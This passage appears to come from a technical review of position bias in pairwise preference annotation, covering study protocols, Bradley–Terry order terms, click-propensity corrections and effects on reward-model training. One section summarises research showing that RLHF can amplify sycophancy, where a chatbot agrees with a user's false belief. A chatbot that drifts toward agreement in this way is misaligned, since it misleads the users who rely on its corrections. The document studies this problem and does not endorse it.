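A tie option keeps undecided annotators from guessing, but there is little direct evidence that it reduces position bias in people. It also leaves fewer decisive choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18% of the judgments kept for analysis were ties, and at that rate a project would need about 3,800 comparisons to get 3,136 decisive ones. Some annotators may use ties too freely. Annotators' tie rates in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who chose ties more often agreed less with the consensus.

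Ties also complicate swap tests, because an annotator may choose a response in one order and declare a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues count these cases separately for automated judges, and the same method would work for people. If annotators choose the same position in both orders for 10 of 100 pairs and declare a tie in only one order for another 15, then 10% of pairs are full reversals and 25% show some disagreement.

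Logging lets researchers look for bias later, but doesn't reduce it. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used timestamps to show that agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Changing standards could explain this, but so could annotators discussing tweets while they worked together.

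Submission times alone are a crude measure of effort. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) estimated the time spent on each text from the gap between submissions, and discarded gaps under one minute or over 20 minutes as probable skips or breaks. Recording when annotators open each item, as well as when they submit their answer, would make skips and breaks easier to recognise.

### A protocol for a pairwise project

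This example assumes 1,000 pairs with four judgments each.

1. Recruit at least 80 annotators and give each of them 50 pairs.
2. For each pair, randomly choose two annotators to see response A on the left and two to see it on the right. Replace any lost judgment with one in the same order.
3. Shuffle the sequence of pairs separately for each annotator.
4. Begin with about five practice pairs that include excellent, average and poor responses, and leave them out of the results.
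5. Offer a tie option, and explain that the sides are random.
6. Divide the work into two sessions of 25 pairs, and mix all the models into both.
7. At least two weeks later, ask each annotator to judge six of the pairs again, three reversed and three in their original order. If everyone returns, this gives 240 repeats of each kind, enough to detect a gap in consistency of about 11 percentage points.
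8. For every judgment, save the annotator's ID, the side of each response, the pair's place in the session, the previous pair and answer, the opening and submission times, any breaks and the version of the interface.
9. Publish how often annotators chose the left response, the number of ties, and a margin of error that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person. With ρ at 0.02 and no ties, this project would have an 80% chance of detecting a left-choice rate of about 53%.

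## Statistical models that estimate and remove order effects

A statistical model can estimate position bias in an existing preference dataset and remove it from the scores if the records include which item came first.

### Adding a position term

The usual correction adds one number, δ, to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that an annotator chooses response i over response j become

r_i − r_j + δ when i comes first,

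r_i − r_j − δ when i comes second.

δ is positive when annotators favour the first position and negative when they favour the second. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit the model with δ to Davidson and Beaver (1977). They point out that it suits both taste tests, where the first sample may have an advantage, and sport, where the home team usually does. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reports that Alan Agresti used a home-advantage term for baseball results.

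For example, annotators choose A over B 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so

r_A − r_B + δ = 0.847

r_A − r_B − δ = 0.

Adding the equations and halving gives r_A − r_B = 0.424, and subtracting them and halving gives δ = 0.424. Without position bias, annotators would choose A with probability σ(0.424), or 60.4%. Averaging the two percentages gives 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.405, so ignoring δ in a balanced design would slightly underestimate the gap.

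With many items, a computer searches for the scores and the δ that best fit all the comparisons. Butler and Whelan explain that, at the best fit, the model predicts the observed number of wins for each item and for the first position. The model is an ordinary logistic regression with δ as the intercept, so most statistical software can fit it. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes BradleyTerry2, a free package with a built-in option for order effects.

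Developers can train a reward model in the same way. They add δ to the score difference if the chosen response came first, subtract it if the chosen response came second, and learn δ along with the model's weights. After training, they discard δ and keep the scores.

### Separating position from quality

A project that compares systems X and Y and always shows X first can't estimate the position bias δ, a problem statisticians call a failure of identification. If annotators choose X 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5. X could be better by 0.5 with no position bias, the two could be equal with δ at 0.5, or X could be worse by 0.5 with δ at 1. All three explanations predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

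Showing Y first in some comparisons solves the problem. Comparisons with other systems can also help if δ is the same for every pair. Suppose A always appears before B, and both always appear before C. Annotators choose A over B 62% of the time (log-odds 0.5), B over C 62% (0.5) and A over C 65% (0.6). Without position bias, the log-odds for A over C would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But that sum includes δ twice, while the direct comparison of A and C includes it once. The difference, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, is therefore δ, and subtracting it from the 0.5 for A over B leaves A with an advantage of 0.1.

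This estimate is fragile because it assumes that the scores add up exactly. Annotators might choose A over C less often than the model predicts for reasons unrelated to position, such as judging that pair by different criteria. Reversing the order of some pairs gives much better evidence of a position effect.

Other terms can fail in the same way. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI judges, includes a term for each judge's tendency to favour models from its own family. If all the judges and models come from two families, this favouritism can exactly offset a difference in quality. Adding a judge from a third family would separate the two.

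### Ties and degrees of preference

If annotators can declare a tie, the model needs a third outcome. Let s be the log-odds in favour of the first response, including δ. In a version that combines Davidson's model of ties with the position term, the probabilities of choosing the first response, a tie and the second response have the ratio

e^(s/2) : ν : e^(−s/2),

where a larger ν means more ties. In the example above, s is 0.847 when A comes first. With ν at 0.5, annotators choose A 57% of the time, declare a tie 19% of the time and choose B 24% of the time. When A comes second, s is zero and the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. Among annotators who make a choice, A still gets 70% and 50%.

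A simpler method counts a tie as half a win for each response. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks AI models from human votes, does this for ties and for votes that both answers are bad. Butler and Whelan say the method can work well if the goal is to estimate the scores rather than the probability of each outcome.

Models can also use the strength of a preference. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models for scales that run from a strong preference for one item, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. A position term in such a model would shift answers along the whole scale, so it could detect a bias that turns "slightly better" into "better" without changing which item is preferred.

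### When the bias differs between pairs

Even a constant δ changes choice rates most when the two responses are close in quality. If δ is 0.405, the first of two equally good responses gets 60% of the choices instead of 50%. A much better response, which would get 95% without position bias, gets 97% when it comes first and 93% when it comes second.

This seems realistic for people who use position to settle close decisions, but not for people who click on the first response without reading. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) proposed a model that fits the second group better. In this model, an annotator judges by quality with probability w and otherwise reacts to something irrelevant, such as position. If w is 0.8 and the remaining choices all go to the first response, equal responses again split 60–40, but the much better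 response gets 96% when it comes first and only 76% when it comes second. Researchers can therefore compare the two models on pairs with an obvious winner.

Bugakova and colleagues tested their model on 13,856 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. When they added simulated workers who always chose the left passage, only their model's ranking remained stable. The test favoured their model because these workers behave just as the model assumes. In a test on search results, they mixed workers who always chose the left option with others who always chose the same search engine, and an older model without any bias terms looked more stable than theirs.

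To let position bias grow with the amount of reading, a model can replace δ with

δ₀ + δ₁L,

where L is the combined length of the two responses, in hundreds of words above the average. If δ₀ is 0.1 and δ₁ is 0.05, the bias is 0.1 for an average pair and 0.4 for one that is 600 words longer. The first of two equal responses would then get 52.5% of the choices in the average pair and 60% in the long one. This term differs from the length terms in many AI rankings, which measure whether people prefer the longer response.

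The bias could also depend on how good both responses are, as sensation weighting would predict. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, developed a model for chess in which ties can be more common and the order effect larger between strong players. Adapting this model to chatbot responses would require separate ratings of quality, because comparisons within each prompt show which response is better but not whether both are good.

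### When annotators have different biases

A model can also give each annotator a separate δ. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, assume that most annotators have no position bias and try to find those who do. Testing each annotator separately at the 5% level would flag about 25 out of 500 unbiased annotators. The method therefore limits the expected share of false alarms among the annotators it flags.

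In a simulation with 50 biased annotators out of 150, the method found nearly all of them, and about 10% to 13% of those it flagged were unbiased. In a real dataset about people's ages, it flagged 17 annotators. One had clicked left 63 times and never right, which is easy to spot without a model. Another had clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, but may have looked at the items and favored the right side only when unsure.

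Partial pooling instead assumes that everyone may have some bias, and pulls each annotator's estimate towards the average. The adjusted estimate is

δ₀ + w(d − δ₀), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

An annotator's position bias can be estimated as wd + (1 − w)δ₀, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²). In this formula, d is the estimate from the annotator's own choices, s is its standard error, δ₀ is the average bias and τ is the standard deviation of true biases across annotators, all in log-odds. Suppose δ₀ is 0.1 and τ is 0.28, a spread of about 7 percentage points. If an annotator chooses the first of two similar responses in 28 of 40 comparisons (70%), d is 0.85 and s is 0.35. Then w is about 0.4 and the adjusted estimate is 0.40, equivalent to choosing the first response 60% of the time. With 280 of 400, w rises to 0.87 and the adjusted estimate to 0.75, or 68%.

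Partial pooling also prevents infinite estimates. Someone who clicks left 63 times out of 63 has a raw δ of infinity, because increasing δ always improves the fit. The Bayesian software in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) lets researchers specify plausible values for the order effect separately from those for the items' scores. Annotators who never look at the responses differ in kind from ordinary annotators, so it is better to remove them first than to pull their estimates towards everyone else's.

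### Earlier answers and changes during a session

A model can account for an annotator's previous choice by adding a term φy to the log-odds of choosing the first response, where y is 1 if the annotator chose the first position last time and −1 if they chose the second. If φ is −0.2 and there is no other bias, an annotator comparing equally good responses picks the first 45% of the time after choosing the first position and 55% after choosing the second. This matches the weaker of the two alternation effects that Mathur and colleagues found in crowdsourced labels.

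This model also needs a separate position term δ for each annotator. Someone who always favors the left response will usually have chosen left last time, so without that term, the estimate of φ will wrongly suggest that one left choice causes the next.

Changes over a session need more flexible terms. Let t be the number of comparisons an annotator has completed, and let the log-odds of choosing the first response be

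a(t)(r_first − r_second) + δ(t).

The sensitivity a(t) measures how much quality affects the choice. An annotator who grows careless might start with a = 1 and δ = 0.1 and end with a = 0.7 and δ = 0.3. If one response is better by 1, this annotator's chance of choosing it falls from 75% to 73% when it comes first and from 71% to 60% when it comes second. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore occurs when the better response comes second, and a test that ignores position would show only about half of that 11-point drop.

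Estimating a and δ separately for each of 200 comparisons would be too noisy to be useful. Analysts can instead estimate them at a few points, such as every 50 comparisons, and join the points with a smooth curve. For ratings, they can fit a similar curve to the scores and subtract it to correct for growing leniency. Either way, different annotators must see the same items at different times. If everyone works through the same shuffled list, analysts can't tell whether scores rose because annotators became more lenient or because the later responses were better.

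*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes how analysts gave less weight to old tennis matches. This makes sense because players' strength changes over time. The stored responses that annotators compare don't change, so giving less weight to early judgments would waste data unless those judgments were less reliable.

### Clicks in ranked lists

Search engines and recommendation sites learn from clicks, which depend strongly on an item's place in the list. The examination model assumes that people click on an item only if they look at it and judge it relevant:

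P(click) = P(examined) × P(judged relevant).

Inverse-propensity weighting uses this model to correct the clicks, weighting each click by 1 divided by its propensity. The propensity is the probability that people examine the position where the clicked item appeared. A site can estimate propensities by randomly moving items between positions for a small share of visitors and comparing the click rates.

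Suppose everyone examines the top place and a quarter of people examine the fourth. Over 1,000 searches, item A gets 300 clicks in the top place and item B gets 100 in the fourth. Each click on A counts once, which gives 300, and each click on B counts four times, which gives 400. The estimate is therefore that 30% of people would judge A relevant and 40% would judge B relevant, so B should rank higher.

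Inverse propensity weighting fails if people click on top results because they trust the search engine. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that weighting generally can't remove this trust bias. If everyone examines the top result and clicks it 90% of the time when it is relevant to them and 20% of the time when it isn't, an item that is relevant to nobody still gets a click rate of 20%. No weight can turn that into zero without also turning every other click rate into zero.

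The paper's correction reweights clicks and subtracts a penalty for positions that people trust too much. In this example, the corrected relevance is (click rate − 0.20) / 0.70. An item relevant to 20% of people is clicked 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of the time, and the formula recovers the correct 20%.

### Position terms in human preferences for AI responses

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the model with ties and a position term to study where chatbots should place advertisements. Annotators compared two versions of the same answer that differed mainly in where the advertisement appeared, with the sides randomized. They answered six questions about each pair, giving 18,576 judgments. Excluding ties, they chose the left version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement had a label and 50.9% when it didn't. Both figures correspond to a δ of only about 0.03.

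That result, from written responses in an ordinary side-by-side display, is good evidence against a large average bias in this task. It is also compatible with no bias. For comparison, the same model's estimates of δ for eight AI judges ranged from −0.87 to 0.47 for overall preference.

The share of left choices had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points across annotators. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 3 points if a person's six answers about each pair were independent, and about 7 if they were always the same. The true standard deviation between annotators could therefore be between zero and about 6 points.

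*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger bias. Its tool shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, while they work. Users accepted the first 86% of the time, which implies a δ of about 1.8. They could accept it by pressing Tab, while the second required Shift and Tab. Chi and colleagues doubt that users were simply pressing the easier key, because users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the first suggestion. But they took 9 seconds to choose the second, and longer still when the two were similar, which suggests that people who chose the first often hadn't compared them closely. Programmers want to get on with their work, so this bias is probably weak evidence about paid annotators.

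Chi and colleagues randomized the order of the answers but ranked the models without a position term, though they tested terms for length and speed. *RSI Arena* does the same for differences in style. A position term would be easy to add to either ranking because both datasets record where each answer appeared.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the Copilot Arena votes for the second suggestion, since these users had probably looked at both. If users who don't read the second suggestion always take the first, the remaining votes give the right preferences. But if position adds a constant 1.8 to the log-odds of choosing the first suggestion, the filter exaggerates preferences. A model that would get 62% of the votes against another without position bias would get about 70% of the remaining ones. The filter also discards most of the data and makes it impossible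 to estimate δ from what is left, because every remaining vote is for the second suggestion.

### When correction adds more error than it removes

Estimating the position effect δ uses some of the information in the data, so the scores become less certain. The typical error in the estimated score gap combines bias and random error. For two similar systems, correcting for position reduces this error only if the true δ is larger than the standard error of its estimate. The table covers the case where one system comes first in 80% of comparisons.

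| Comparisons | True δ | Typical error without a position term | Typical error with a position term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated order effect δ is 0.25, so correcting a bias of 0.10 adds more error than it removes. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the correction is clearly worthwhile.

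If each system comes first half the time, a single δ adds almost no uncertainty, so there is little reason to leave it out. More detailed position terms may make little difference in that case. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) found that fitting a separate δ for each feature an AI judge compared hardly changed the scores.

Estimating a separate term for each annotator takes far more data. With 10 comparisons per person, the standard error of an individual δ is about 0.63, more than twice the spread of 0.28 in the pooling example. With 50 comparisons it is about 0.28, so unpooled estimates would be only about as accurate as a single shared estimate. Partial pooling is safer in both cases because it pulls individual estimates closer to the group average when they are less precise. Liu and colleagues found that judge-specific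 position terms reduced prediction error by 14% to 23% in four datasets, but their AI judges made an average of almost 1,000 judgments each per dataset, and few human annotators make that many.

Inverse-propensity weighting has the same weakness at positions that people rarely look at. If only 2% of people look at the 30th result, each click counts as 50. An item that 40% of people would judge relevant gets about 8 clicks in 1,000 searches, give or take 3, so its corrected total is about 400, give or take 140. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this noise. A cap of 10 would reduce the uncertainty to about 28, but it would also lower the expected total to 80, making the item look much less relevant than it is.

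## When randomized position bias is harmless for reward learning

Developers can often leave the position term δ out of a reward model and still learn which responses are better. This works if they randomized the order and if being shown first helps every response by the same amount. If it helps some responses more than others, the model can rank a worse response above a better one, however many labels the developers collect.

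### Why the ranking survives

Let d be the true score gap between responses A and B, positive when A is better. Annotators choose A with probability σ(d + δ) when it comes first and σ(d − δ) when it comes second. If both orders are equally likely and the reward model ignores them, the choice rate for A is

P = ½[σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)].

Since σ(d − δ) = 1 − σ(δ − d), this is the same as

P = ½ + ½[σ(δ + d) − σ(δ − d)].

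Because σ is strictly increasing, the term in brackets is positive exactly when δ + d > δ − d, that is, when d > 0. A therefore wins more than half the choices if it is better and fewer than half if it is worse, whatever the size or direction of δ. The same holds if δ differs between annotators, because an average of rates above ½ is also above ½.

The score gap shrinks. If d and δ are both 1, annotators choose A 88.1% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69.0%, compared with 73.1% without position bias. A Bradley–Terry model converts 69.0% into a gap of 0.80 instead of 1.

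Collecting more data doesn't restore the missing 0.20. Medical statisticians call this problem noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that even in a perfect randomized trial of any size, the odds ratio changes when analysts adjust for a variable that predicts the outcome. In preference data, that variable is position.

A smaller gap may not matter much. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which is enough to pick the best of several. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a correct ranking is also enough for training to improve a chatbot under the usual objective, which balances high scores against staying close to the original model. Their proof guarantees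 some improvement, but not the largest possible. Smaller gaps make training change the chatbot less, though developers could compensate by letting it move further from the original.

The argument extends to more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. With a constant δ and random order, a better response beats any given opponent more often than a worse response does, so position bias doesn't change the ranking.

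### The cost in labels

Position bias brings choice rates closer to ½, which makes small differences in quality harder to detect. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, it multiplies the better one's lead by 4σ(δ)[1 − σ(δ)]. The number of labels needed to detect that lead is multiplied by 1 over the square of this factor. With δ at 1, the factor is 0.786, so a project needs 62% more labels (1/0.786² ≈ 1.62).

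| δ | Choices for the first of two equal responses | Extra labels if the model ignores order | Extra labels if the model includes δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 54% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 320% | 105% |

The first row corresponds to the bias in Askable's voice comparisons and the last to the bias in Copilot Arena. Ignoring a bias of a few percentage points therefore does little harm, but a very large bias is harmful even with perfect randomization.

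Including δ reduces the number of labels needed because some of the randomness in the choices comes from which response came first, and the model can account for that part. Yu and Altman (2015), in *Factors affecting the impact of covariate adjustment for binary outcomes*, similarly report that adjusting for a patient characteristic that predicts the outcome makes treatment effects in clinical trials easier to detect, even when the treatment groups are balanced.

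Position bias can increase the number of labels needed even when annotators choose each position half the time overall. If δ is 1 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half, a model that ignores order needs 62% more labels.

### When coming first helps one response more

Now suppose that coming first adds δ_i to the log-odds for response i but δ_j for response j. With random order, annotators choose i at the rate

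½[σ(d + δ_i) + σ(d − δ_j)],

where d is again positive if i is better. This is above ½ only if

d > (δ_j − δ_i)/2.

Suppose i's lead d is 0.2, δ_i is 0.2 and δ_j is 1.0. With these biases, i would need a lead of more than 0.4 to win. Annotators choose i 59.9% of the time when it comes first and 31.0% when it comes second, an average of 45.4%, so they choose j more often even though it is the worse response.

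A difference in length could cause this. Suppose j is long and i is short. Annotators who start with j may get tired and skim or skip i, while those who start with i still have the patience to read j. Response j then gains more than i from coming first. This is plausible because order effects in surveys were larger for long questions, but the reversal is a derived result that nobody has yet demonstrated in preference data.

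Adding a single position term doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the log-odds of choosing i are 0.4 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. A model with a constant δ fits both numbers exactly with d = −0.2 and δ = 0.6, so it also ranks j higher. In effect, each response's score rises by half of its own first-place advantage, and it is impossible to distinguish this increase from better quality using choices alone.

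Separating the two requires other evidence. A project could randomly assign some annotators to answer a short question about each response before choosing, which would make them read both. If the long response's lead disappeared in that group, incomplete reading would be the likely cause.

### How training can enlarge the error

Training a chatbot with a reward model that overrates long responses would make it write more of them. Suppose long and short responses are equally good, but appearing first adds 1.0 to a long response's log-odds of being chosen and only 0.2 to a short one's. With randomized order, annotators then choose the long response 59% of the time, and its fitted score is 0.37 higher. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the chatbot's odds of writing a long response are multiplied by e^(0.37β), where β is the strength of optimization. A chatbot that originally wrote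 long responses half the time would write them 59% of the time with β at 1 and 86% with β at 5.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same process for sycophancy, here a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes annotators' choices, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction exactly when annotators' average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive. Weak optimization then makes the chatbot agree more often. Strong optimization usually does too, but a few responses with extreme scores can reverse this effect.

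To test the theory, they used factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On these questions, picking the highest-scoring response from larger samples made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement less common.

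This is good evidence that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward. It doesn't establish that annotators caused the bias, because Shapira and colleagues measured finished reward models, not the annotators' choices. For position bias, the amplification has also only been derived, not observed. It requires a bias that favours some kind of content. If order is random and δ is constant, position bias doesn't create such a bias in a model that scores one response at a time.

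### Biases that differ between pairs

Even if appearing first helps both responses in a pair equally, δ may be larger for some pairs than for others. Each pair's winner is still correct, but the fitted gaps are no longer comparable across pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 0.9. If δ is 1 when annotators compare A with C and 0 when they compare B with C, the fitted gaps are 0.80 and 0.90, and B appears better than A.

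Direct comparisons of A and B would help. If all three pairs were compared equally often, A would return to first place, even if δ were also 1 for A and B. But reward models rarely have such complete data. As Sun and colleagues note, annotators typically compare each response only once, and the reward model has to infer the response's score from features it shares with other responses. If δ is larger for a particular topic or style, the model could therefore learn score gaps that are too small for responses with that topic or style.

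### One label or several

Individual labels are often wrong even when the overall ranking is correct. If d and δ are both 1 and the better response comes second, annotators choose it only half the time. These errors matter less in a large dataset because similar responses appear first in other pairs, so the reward model can still learn what those responses have in common.

However, single labels don't show why annotators disagree. A 69% choice rate could come from a shared preference weakened by position bias or from annotators with different tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each choice, a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much annotators' preferences vary.

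Collecting several labels helps much less if all the annotators see the pair in the same order. Suppose d is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the project reduces each pair's labels to a majority verdict before training. The table shows how often the better response wins, averaged over both orders:

| Labels per pair | Same order for all annotators | Separate random order for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.8% |
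| 5 | 61.7% | 67.8% |
| Very many | 50% | 100% |

If all annotators see the responses in the same order and there are very many labels, the majority always chooses the first response, because δ is larger than d. The majority verdicts then contain no information about which response is better. Either drawing the order separately for each annotator or training on the individual labels instead of the majority verdict avoids this.

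### Shifts that annotators share

If everyone's position bias grows during a session, the ranking within each pair stays the same, because the formula works for any δ. But the bias could differ between kinds of pair if some kinds always come late. Shuffling the sequence for each annotator prevents this.

Random order does not protect against a shared shift towards a type of content. In the earlier example, based on the hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain affects 20% of judgments and makes annotators 15 points more likely to choose a comforting response in those judgments. If they would otherwise choose it 47.5% of the time, the overall rate rises to 50.5%, and the comforting response wins despite being slightly worse.

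This result is also derived, and the size of any such shift in preference data is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was linked to lenient harm ratings, which is an observed case of error that leans one way, though it wasn't an order effect. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Experiments with noisy labels

For two responses of similar quality, a position bias of δ = 1 with randomized order has about the same effect as reversing 11% of the labels at random, and δ = 0.5 has about the same effect as reversing 3%. Researchers have tested how well training tolerates wrong labels by deliberately adding errors, and most of these experiments used far higher error rates than these.

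Nishimori and colleagues prove that randomizing response order can make asymmetric errors equivalent to symmetric ones. If annotators wrongly choose the first response in 25% of the cases where the second is better, and wrongly choose the second in 5% of the cases where the first is better, random order makes the result equivalent to reversing 15% of all labels. The proof assumes that errors are equally likely for every pair, but position bias changes close decisions more often. The derivation for a constant δ doesn't need this assumption.

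Nishimori and colleagues also mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses regardless of quality. Randomizing the order wouldn't make that bias symmetric, because the annotator would favour GPT-4's response on either side of the screen.

In one of their experiments, a neural network learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits which digit was larger. With the standard Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% with no added errors to 73.9% with 20% of the labels reversed and 58.3% with 40% reversed. With one of the losses they recommend, accuracy fell from 92.2% with no added errors to 86.8% with 20% reversed and 70.8% with 40% reversed. Random errors should preserve the ranking if data are unlimited, but this network trained on a limited dataset 100 times over and may have memorized many of the wrong labels.

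Reversing labels reduced chatbots' performance less. An AI judge preferred a small language model's responses to reference responses 84.5% of the time when the model was trained on 20,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset with the original labels, and 79.6% of the time when 40% of the labels were reversed.

Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. They made errors more common in close decisions, which is more realistic for position bias. As errors increased, the trained model made worse choices when picking the best of 500 responses. The Bradley–Terry model did better than a simpler classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as errors increased.

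*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added errors to graded preferences from HelpSteer2. Moving every label up or down by one grade at random barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, which was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This result may not extend to position bias, which can reverse the winner. A one-grade change can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it never reverses the winner.

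Their other test replaced labels with random grades, which does reverse some winners. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences, close to the effect of a δ of 1. With that change, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench but stayed at 65.4% on RM-Bench. When half the labels were replaced, accuracy fell to 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench.

These experiments suggest that moderate errors unrelated to content do limited harm. They don't test errors that favour a particular kind of response, which are more dangerous.

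### Reward models that read both responses

The derivation applies to reward models that score one response at a time. These models never receive the order, so they can't learn to favour a position. A pairwise reward model takes two responses as input and predicts the winner. If its input keeps the order the annotators saw, it can learn their position bias even if that order was randomized, because the labels still favour the position the annotators favoured.

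The standard remedy is to train on each pair in both orders and reverse the label in the second copy. Each position then wins exactly half the time, so favouring one doesn't reduce the model's training loss. The score gaps still shrink, as they do for single-response models.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tested this with a model that writes a justification before naming the better response:

| RewardBench category | With flipped copies | Without flipped copies |
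|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 82.2 | 76.1 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 86.8 |

Most of the gain was in Chat-Hard, where the model has to tell good responses from even better ones. Position bias should matter most there, and the paper suggests that flipping reduced it. But flipping also doubles the number of training examples, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The best single-response model scored 94.1 overall, so in this study avoiding the pairwise format worked better than correcting its position bias.

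Position bias in a pairwise model can come from sources other than annotators. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that pairwise reward models often start with a bias inherited from their base language model. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model at first favoured the later response but moved towards an even split during reinforcement learning. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) found that pairwise models became more consistent with more training data.

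Some models remain very sensitive to order after training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that scored 75.8 or 29.6 on an instruction-following test, depending on the order of the responses. Training on both orders doesn't always solve the problem. The best pairwise model in *J1* (2025) was trained this way and still gave inconsistent verdicts in up to 20% of cases.

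The harm also depends on how developers use the scores. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), an automated judge compared images in only one order and chose the first 62.5% of the time. An image generator trained on its scores through reinforcement learning scored 3.84 points lower than one trained with both orders. When the judge's scores decided which of eight images to keep, the loss was 16.4 points. The paper's explanation, which is consistent with the results but not demonstrated, is that the bias acted mainly as noise during reinforcement learning because position was unrelated to image quality, but directly favoured early images during selection.
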